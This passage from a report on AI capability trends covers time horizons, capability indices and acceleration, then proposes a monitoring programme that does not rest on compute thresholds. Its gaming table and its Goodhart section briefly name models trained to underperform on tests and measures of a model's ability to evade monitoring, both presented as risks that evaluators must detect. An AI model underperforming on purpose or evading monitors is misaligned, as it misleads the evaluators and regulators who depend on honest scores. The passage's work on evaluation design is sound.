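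The trend has become steeper since the measure began. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A doubling time of 210 days means growth of about 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, gave the rate as tenfold a year, which means a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

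Measuring the next few doublings will be expensive. If four people each spend 40 hours on a task at $100 an hour, timing that one task costs $16,000, and fifty such tasks cost $800,000. After another two doublings, the cost would be four times as large. Estimating how long people would take is cheaper, but the measured horizon then depends partly on the estimators' judgment.

Many long jobs also have no automatic test of success. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful, and models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but such grades can't be turned into a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on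 hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Results from inside companies suggest a large gap between tests and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google with estimates made by converting capability-index scores into METR horizons. For the same models, the converted estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the frontier on September 1, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's estimate of the 80% horizon. OpenAI's estimate was therefore about 12 minutes.

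This comparison shows that benchmark horizons shouldn't be read as the length of job that can be handed to a model, but it is weaker evidence of how capable the models are. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to length. Suppose 15% of real requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the system must then succeed on 94% of the rest, or odds of 16 to 1. In the example above, the 80% horizon would drop from 2 hours to 30 minutes with no change in the system. Extrapolating from an index adds further error.

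Time horizons measure a whole system, including its tools and token budget, and changing the token budget alone can move the horizon by several doublings. Time horizons can therefore show how large a gain is, but not what caused it.

### How a capability index links benchmarks

A capability index can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models link their benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts models on a single scale with the equation

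$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply that benchmark separates models. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose two benchmarks both have $\alpha=1$. On the easier one, model A scores 27% and model B scores 88%, which puts B 3 units ahead of A. On the harder one, B scores 27% and a newer model C scores 88%, so C is 3 units ahead of B. C is then 6 units ahead of A, although A and C have no benchmark in common.

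The result depends on the estimated sharpness. If the harder benchmark really has an $\alpha$ of 1.5, the same two scores put C only 2 units ahead of B. A statistical program estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and sharpness together by looking for the values that best reproduce the known scores. To do this well, it needs plenty of overlap in the benchmarks that different models have taken. Lewis counts about 200 models in Epoch's data and notes that most have taken only a minority of the benchmarks.

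The units are arbitrary. GPT-5 originally scored 2.7 on the index and now scores 150, because Epoch changed the scale. A rise from 100 to 150 therefore doesn't mean that capability improved by 50%.

### Has progress accelerated?

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration using four measures: its index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each, including a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date.

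A more flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the scores of models released in the next six months, then added one more release to the data and repeated. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a company that releases small updates every month can seem to progress faster than one that releases the same improvement all at once.

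Three of the four measures accelerated. The best overall description was a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as before. Several other accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well, so the growth rate and the forecast remain uncertain.

The exception was WeirdML V2, the test without external tools, which a single straight line predicted best. This is only weak evidence that tools and longer runs drove the speedup elsewhere, because Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is too little data to reliably detect a change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well.

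Forecasts depend on whether a gain is a one-time jump or a steeper slope. If an index was rising by 10 points a year and then rises by 25 in one year, the slope could now be 25, or there could have been a jump of 10 on top of a slope of 15. The index would rise another 25 points next year in the first case, but only 15 in the second. The same ambiguity affects METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has about doubled. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replotted the data and found that a jump at Claude Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well.

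Lewis raises a more basic doubt, that part of the acceleration comes from the tests themselves if the index has shifted towards what reasoning models do best. Designers build benchmarks to separate the current best models, and many of those released since 2024 test mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning. These newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. METR's suite also joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, and its trend steepens at about the point where they meet, so the two measures may share a distortion instead of confirming each other. WeirdML, a single test with no such join, is the one measure that shows no acceleration.

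Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. It is also hard to distinguish from the ordinary explanation, because reasoning models and reasoning benchmarks arrived together. Running old and new models on one fixed set of tasks, with enough easy and hard ones to cover the whole period, would help separate the two.

### No equal units

A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at 10 degrees as at 30. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has units like this, so questions such as "how much better?" have no definite answer.

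Time horizons show the problem most clearly. Opus 4.5's horizon was 293 minutes and Opus 4.6's was 719. If minutes were equal units of capability, that step would be larger than all previous progress in AI. On a logarithmic scale, it is only about 1.3 doublings. Lewis finds that each doubling corresponds to about 6 percentage points on METR's tasks, so the same results can appear as an exponential curve in minutes or a straight line in percentage points. The exponential may come from people, because the time a person needs could grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them.

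A capability index doesn't solve this, because the spacing between its values depends on the S-shaped curve chosen. Epoch's curve treats a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Other curves can fit the scores about as well and give different spacing. Pretraining loss has exact units, but nobody knows how much capability a given fall in loss corresponds to.

The best reply is that many useful comparisons need a reliable order but not equal units, as long as they also use a quantity that has real units, such as months, dollars or training operations.

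| Statement | Does it hold if only the order is known? |
|---|---|
| Model B does better than model A on these tasks | Yes |
| Open models reached this level eight months after closed ones | Yes, because the gap is in months |
| The new scaffold matches a plain model with five times the training compute | Yes, if somebody tested that larger model |
| B's lead over A is twice A's lead over C | No |
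| Progress was twice as fast this year as last year | No, because the two years cover different levels |

The last row shows why claims of acceleration are hard to establish. Suppose an index rises from 130 to 140 in twelve months and from 140 to 150 in the next six. Progress doubled in speed only if the two steps are equally large. If the second is really half as large as the first, the speed was constant. By contrast, if one company's models took twelve months to go from 130 to 140 and another's took six, the second company covered the same stretch in half the time, however large that stretch is.

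Compute-equivalent gain is reliable for the same reason, as long as an evaluator finds the matching model by testing it. The formula $10^{g/s}$ is less reliable because it assumes that points are evenly spaced over the relevant range.

Even the ranking of models depends on the tests and the scaffold. A model that leads in coding can trail in medicine, and changing the scaffold can reverse the order of two models on the same benchmark. An evaluator should therefore check that a ranking holds across several kinds of task before calling one system more capable in general.

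### A series that separates the sources of growth

Most published trends cover only the newest model in whatever setup was current. To track each source of growth separately, an evaluator has to keep a reference system frozen and rerun parts of it in every evaluation round. The results below are invented, and all the scores come from the same tasks.

| System | Start | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
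| Frozen reference: old model, old scaffold, old budget | 40% | 41% | 40% |
| Old model, newest scaffold, old budget | 40% | 44% | 46% |
| Old model, newest scaffold, newest budget | 40% | 49% | 54% |
| Newest model, old scaffold, old budget | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Newest model, newest scaffold, newest budget | 40% | 61% | 77% |

The frozen system's score, in the first row, should stay flat. If it had risen to 46%, something outside the system would have changed, such as the grader, the hardware or the weights served under the model's name. The evaluator would need to find the cause before interpreting any other row.

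Over the year, the complete system gained 37 points. With the old model, the new scaffold added 6 points and the larger budget another 8. With the old setup, the new models added 18. The remaining 5 points appeared only when everything changed together, like the interaction in the two-by-two comparison of models and scaffolds. This part was 2 points at month 6, so the newer model may benefit more from the scaffold and budget, though confirming a 3-point difference would require very many runs. Tools and memory can each have a separate row.

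The table also allows a comparison that doesn't depend on equal units. After a year of changes to its scaffold and budget, the old model scored 54%. In the old setup, the newest model available at month 6 scored 50%, and the newest at month 12 scored 58%. On these tasks, a year of changes to the scaffold and budget therefore raised the score by as much as between six and twelve months of model progress would have. An outside evaluator can make this calculation without training anything, which is a big advantage over compute-equivalent gain.

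Keeping the reference runnable takes planning because companies withdraw old models. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite and new testing software in January, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of its 33 models. It left out the other 19 because some were no longer available, some had been far from the frontier, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold.

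At least one reference model should therefore have downloadable weights, stored with the exact software that runs it. For a commercial model, the evaluator should choose a successor early and test both models in at least one round before the provider withdraws the old one. Saved outputs also help because a corrected grader can rescore them, but they can't show how the old model would have done on new tasks.

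### Replacing tasks without breaking the series

Every task set eventually becomes too easy, or its answers leak. The evaluator then has to run several systems on both the old set and the new one to find out how much harder the new one is. With three systems and invented scores, the overlap might look like this:

| System | Old tasks | New tasks | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 20% | 1.39 |
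| Q | 70% | 38% | 1.34 |
| R | 85% | 61% | 1.29 |

The new tasks are harder by about 1.34 in log-odds, and the difference is nearly the same for all three systems. If a later model scores 75% on the new tasks, its log-odds are 1.10. Adding 1.34 gives 2.44, which corresponds to about 92% on the old tasks. Adding the average difference in percentage points instead would give an impossible score of 104%.

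If the differences had been 1.4, 0.9 and 0.3, a single adjustment would not work. The new tasks would be testing something that R does much better than P, and the evaluator should start a separate series for them. The overlap should also include systems with different scaffolds and budgets. Otherwise, a new set on which long runs happen to score better could make the whole series appear to jump.

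Each link adds some error. If the adjustment has a standard error of 0.15 in log-odds, the total after four independent replacements is 0.30, or about 7 percentage points for a system that solves half the tasks. Evaluators can make direct comparisons over longer periods if they replace only part of the set each time and keep a few private tasks for the whole series. In METR's January revision, the new horizon estimates generally fell within the confidence intervals of the old ones. Those intervals were wide, however, so this check could have missed a moderate shift.

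## Building a monitoring programme that does not rest on training scale

Several laws use training compute to decide which AI models deserve scrutiny. A model's training compute is fixed when training ends, so regulators need other measurements to detect improvements that come from scaffolds, tools, memory and inference compute.

### Compute thresholds in law, December 2026

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, as the US think tank Third Way notes. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover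 or €15 million. Legislators amended the Act in 2026, and it is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

Three US states have comparable laws. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York's RAISE Act originally also covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output, but according to the Center for Data Innovation, amendments in March 2026 replaced that wording with California's. Illinois has passed SB 315, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

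SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but no California law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) says SB 53 is meant to generate risk evidence that government bodies can then check. The compute threshold therefore helps determine which developers must supply that evidence.

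Congress has not passed an equivalent. A bipartisan draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years, but nobody has formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

### Compute as a first filter

In a 2025 article written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI gives the main arguments for keeping compute thresholds. A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will use before training starts, and an auditor can check the figure afterwards and compare it across companies. The developers who spend the most on compute will also probably continue to produce the most capable models.

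A compute threshold also lets developers below it show that they are exempt without running capability tests. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite estimates that about 30 public models exceeded 10²⁵ operations in April 2025, and only two exceeded 10²⁶. LawAI, a legal research group, calls compute an excellent initial filter and recommends capability evaluations as a complement.

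A fixed compute threshold captures more models each year because training runs grow. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. For a threshold that instead covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run, their median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Regulators would then need to know the size of the largest run, which developers may not want to reveal.

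### What the count misses

A filter that misses dangerous models fails at its purpose, which is worse than wasting effort by catching too many. Reinforcement learning is one reason a compute count can miss them. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which it thinks OpenAI made from GPT-4o with less than 10% extra training compute. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1 also uses more compute to answer each question. A model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations of pretraining could receive 10% more and still be below the EU's threshold.

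Training compute is harder to count when a model is distilled from another. Suppose a company trains a large model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, spends 2 × 10²⁴ generating output from it, and trains a small model on that output with 6 × 10²⁴. If the rule covers only the small model's own training, the count is 6 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds. If it covers all three steps, the count is about 1.3 × 10²⁶, above both. But the full count would put even a modest distilled model, such as one that only corrects spelling, in the same class as the large one.

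The same difficulty arises with text that other models generate for training. In Microsoft's phi-4, for example, such text accounted for about 25% of the pretraining compute budget. The EU includes this compute, while President Biden's now-revoked executive order on AI did not. Neither counts the reward models that grade answers during reinforcement learning.

Regulators could keep up with better pretraining methods by lowering the training threshold every year or two, but Epoch AI doubts that this would be enough, because nobody knows how much capability each newer use of compute adds or how these uses interact. No training threshold can account for the inference compute or better scaffolds that developers and customers add after training.

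Another option is to regulate companies instead of models. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper recommends this, citing banking and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. California's revenue test goes part of the way. SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would go further. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model above 10²⁵ operations. A company could not avoid coverage by training its next model more efficiently. The bill would still exclude a small firm that builds an unusually good scaffold around somebody else's model.

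### The debate over loss limits

Pachocki has proposed using pretraining loss to set limits as well as to track progress. Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki acknowledges. Losses are hard to compare across companies, a loss figure doesn't indicate which dangers to test for, loss doesn't capture progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. The three, who work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a third party could solve the comparison problem by building a shared test set.

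They worry more that developers could game the loss. A model that gives the letter Z zero probability has infinite loss on any text containing one, yet it could be extremely capable. A developer could also mix a random guess into every prediction with a weight of 10%. This would not change which token the model ranks first, but it would raise the loss by up to $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105, which is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An auditor who read the code would notice both tricks. Changing the tokenizer or training the model to predict several tokens at once would be harder to judge, because a developer can have good reasons for either.

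A loss limit would also leave reinforcement learning unrestricted. Kaplan objects that the limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous, according to oaoage. Larsen and colleagues think current base models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. Those systems could then build more capable ones despite the limit.

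Their other main concern is that better training algorithms would accumulate unused while a limit is in force. If a limit lasts six months while training methods continue to improve sixfold a year, methods about 2.4 times as efficient will be available but unused by the end. A company that breaks the limit, or a rival that steals the methods, can then catch up quickly. Larsen and colleagues reply that the delay would still provide extra time, and that developers could lift the limit gradually. They conclude that a loss limit would help if a reasonable third party enforced it, but less than other proposals would. They would prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms too.

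Kaplan would combine several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures include the effects of reinforcement learning and are more closely tied to the dangers, but they depend more on the judgment of whoever chooses the tests.

Another option is to limit the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capabilities work and largely ignore activities that use little compute. The second rule could miss gains made after training, because an engineer can write a much better scaffold with very little compute.

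A developer that wanted to stay under a limit could game any of these measures:

| Measure | How a developer could game it | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Distil from a larger model, or spend more compute during use | Report the larger model's compute and typical inference budgets |
| Pretraining loss | Make predictions worse on the audited text | Use private test text, and inspect code and training data |
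| Capability score | Test with a weak scaffold or a small budget, or train the model to underperform | Let outside evaluators do their own elicitation |
| Ability to evade monitoring | Test against an unusually strong monitor | Fix the monitor and the tasks in advance |
| AI's effect on research speed | Choose a favourable definition or unit of work | Keep the definition fixed and re-score old samples |
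| Compute spent on capabilities | Label the work as safety or product development | Count doubtful cases as capabilities work |
| Company spending | Move research to a partner or subsidiary | Add up spending across connected companies |

Gaming several measures at once is harder than gaming one, especially when the evidence comes from different people. For example, a company might report an unchanged capability score while its own staff hand much more of their research to the same model.

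### A minimum set of measurements

The programme below keeps training compute and loss as early signals and also tracks the sources of growth that they miss. The costs are illustrative and assume 100 tasks, five attempts at each, $5 for an attempt with a budget of 10 million tokens, and engineering time at $100 an hour. The triggers are starting points that evaluators should adjust to the noise in their own data.

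| Quantity | Who holds the data | How often | Cost per round | Change that triggers a new evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute, reinforcement-learning compute and loss | Developer | Every training run | Very little | More compute or lower loss than any model already evaluated |
| Scores at several budgets, in a fixed scaffold | Anyone with access to the model | Before release, then every three months | $2,500 | A 5-point rise at any budget, or a curve still rising at the cap |
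| Score in the best available scaffold | Developer or a well-funded evaluator | Every three months, and after a major scaffold release | $10,500, including 80 hours of engineering | A 5-point rise |
| Gain from tools | Anyone with access to the system | When the system gets a new kind of tool | $2,500 for runs without the tool | The tool makes a new kind of action possible |
| Gain from memory | Anyone able to save and reset the system's memory | Every six months | About $7,200 | The gain is still growing at the end of the series |
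| Reliability | Whoever ran the repeated attempts | Every round | Nothing extra | A 10-point rise in the share of tasks solved in all five attempts |
| Internal use | Developer | Monthly | Staff time to classify a sample of work | The share of research that AI leads rises by half, or agents get wider permissions |
| Deployment scale | Developer, resellers and large customers | Monthly | Very little, from billing records | Use doubles, or spreads to a new high-risk field |

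The runs at 10 million tokens also provide the smaller-budget scores and reliability figures. If every test is due, the total cost is about $22,700. That is small for a frontier developer but a serious expense for a university group. Harder tasks would cost far more.

With 100 tasks, noise alone will sometimes produce a 5-point rise. A sensitive trigger is still reasonable because a false alarm usually leads only to another round of tests. The evaluator should rerun the affected tests, along with the frozen reference system, before starting anything more expensive.

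The follow-up can also start with cheap tests and move to more expensive ones. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes three kinds of test. For biological weapons, an evaluator can first check whether the new model scores consistently below one already judged safe on biology benchmarks. If it doesn't, the evaluator can test whether the model can help a novice with a step that experts consider a bottleneck, such as laboratory work. In the most expensive test, novices attempt a simulated version of the whole process, some with the model and some without.

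A low benchmark score shouldn't always end the process. The Forum notes that a model with a qualitatively new ability, such as using a computer, may need separate tests even if it does worse on older benchmarks. A new kind of tool is therefore a trigger by itself.

A change in deployment needs a different response from changes in the other rows. If use doubles but the scores stay the same, repeating the capability tests will add little information. The evaluator should instead examine what people are doing with the system and whether the safeguards and human reviewers can handle the extra volume.

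### Retesting after release

A pre-release test covers only the scaffolds, tools and budgets available at the time. Customers may later connect the same model to their own databases, give it months of memory or run it for days. The developer's own product will change too.

Some proposed rules would not account for improvements made without changing a model's weights. Under SB 27, a large developer could not use a frontier model to automate its AI research until a set period had passed since the last change to the model's weights. A new scaffold would not restart that period, even if it improved the system more than a round of training would.

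A monitoring programme can anticipate later gains by keeping separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, as Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* did for three agent benchmarks. The low forecast assumes nobody has optimised the agent, while the high one allows for better scaffolds, tools and prompts. The gap between them is a rough estimate of the capability users might add after release.

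### The safety buffer

If a developer waits to act until a test shows a dangerous capability, the system may have had it for months. A safety buffer avoids this by setting the action level below the dangerous one. The gap should cover the improvement expected before the developer can test again and respond, plus an allowance for measurement error:

$$A = D - r\,(T+w) - 1.645\,s.$$

$A$ is the score at which the developer acts, and $D$ is the score considered dangerous. $r$ is the expected pace of improvement, $T$ is the time between tests, and $w$ is the time needed to finish a test and put safeguards in place. $s$ is the standard error of the score, and multiplying it by 1.645 leaves about a 5% chance of missing a breach because of noise, if the other values are right.

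Suppose experts consider a score of 70% on a set of hacking tasks dangerous. The developer tests its released model every three months in the best available scaffold, and a test and the response to it take another two months. In the invented series used earlier for tracking growth, new scaffolds and larger budgets raised an old model's score by 14 points in a year. At that pace, the score would rise by 5.8 points in five months. The standard error is 3 points, and the allowance for measurement error is 4.9 points. The action level is therefore 70 − 5.8 − 4.9, or about 59%.

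| Situation | Expected improvement | Action level | Decision if the system scores 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every three months, 14 points a year | 5.8 points | 59% | Continue |
| Tests every three months, pace doubles | 11.7 points | 53% | Act |
| Tests every month, pace doubles | 7.0 points | 58% | Continue |

The same score therefore leads to different decisions depending on the pace of growth, and past rates can be badly out of date. Epoch AI found that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024, about six months after Epoch's own capability index sped up. A developer's buffer based on the earlier rates would have been too small.

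Monthly tests permit a smaller buffer, but eight more rounds a year at $10,500 each would cost $84,000. Responding faster also permits a smaller buffer. If the developer had safeguards ready and could test and respond in two weeks instead of two months, the action level in the second row would rise from 53% to about 57%.

The buffer for a developer's next model has to be larger. In the same series, models, scaffolds and budgets together added 37 points in a year, which puts the action level at about 50%. If the weights are downloadable, the buffer must cover everything users might add for as long as the model remains useful, because the developer can't withdraw the weights after a bad test. Three years of gains at 14 points a year would come to 42 points.

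The calculation assumes steady improvement, but a sudden jump can exceed any reasonable buffer. Switching scaffolds, for example, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench by 36 points. A monitoring programme therefore needs both regular tests and tests triggered by events such as a major scaffold release. A percentage point also represents a different amount of improvement near the top or bottom of a scale than in the middle, so log-odds are safer for measuring large changes.

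The dangerous level is usually the least certain number, because experts have to judge what score on a set of tasks corresponds to real harm. They may disagree by more than the whole buffer. If they do, the developer should use the lower end of their range and record the reasons, so that others can challenge the choice.

### Cost, confidentiality and access

High budgets can make the programme unaffordable. One of the longest MirrorCode runs cost $2,600, so 100 tasks of that size with five attempts each would cost $1.3 million. An evaluator could instead run ten such tasks twice for $52,000, choosing them from the kinds of work on which the curve was still rising. Ten tasks would reveal only large changes, which are the ones that would require action.

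AI companies hold much of the necessary data. Outsiders can measure public models' scores, reliability and gains from tools, but they need the developer's help to learn about training compute, internal use or total deployment. OpenAI's loss record includes an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. A programme that starts at public release would miss the period when only the company's own staff use such a model, possibly to build the next one.

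Evaluators' access is still mostly voluntary in the United States. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Moses reports that California's SB 813 creates a tier of government-credentialed auditors but doesn't require developers to hire one. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft, by mid-November, recommendations on mandatory verification and embedded auditors. The European Commission has the power to evaluate models, which puts it in a stronger position if it has enough staff to use that power.

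Confidentiality limits what evaluators can publish even when they have access. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Any monitoring agreement should include at least these rights. Where exact figures are too sensitive, a company could publish ranges, such as whether training compute was above or below 10²⁶ operations, and let an auditor confirm the ranges privately.

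Public metrics are also subject to Goodhart's law, which OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* states as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Companies want high scores when they advertise a model, and might want low ones if a limit applied, so the evaluator has to check for both leaked answers and deliberate underperformance.

Even without gaming, a public benchmark does not stay useful for long. The best score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Understanding AI reports that companies then stopped publishing MMLU scores, presumably because errors in about 6.5% of the questions left little room for improvement. A monitoring body should therefore choose its own tasks, keep some of them private and prepare replacements before the old ones saturate.
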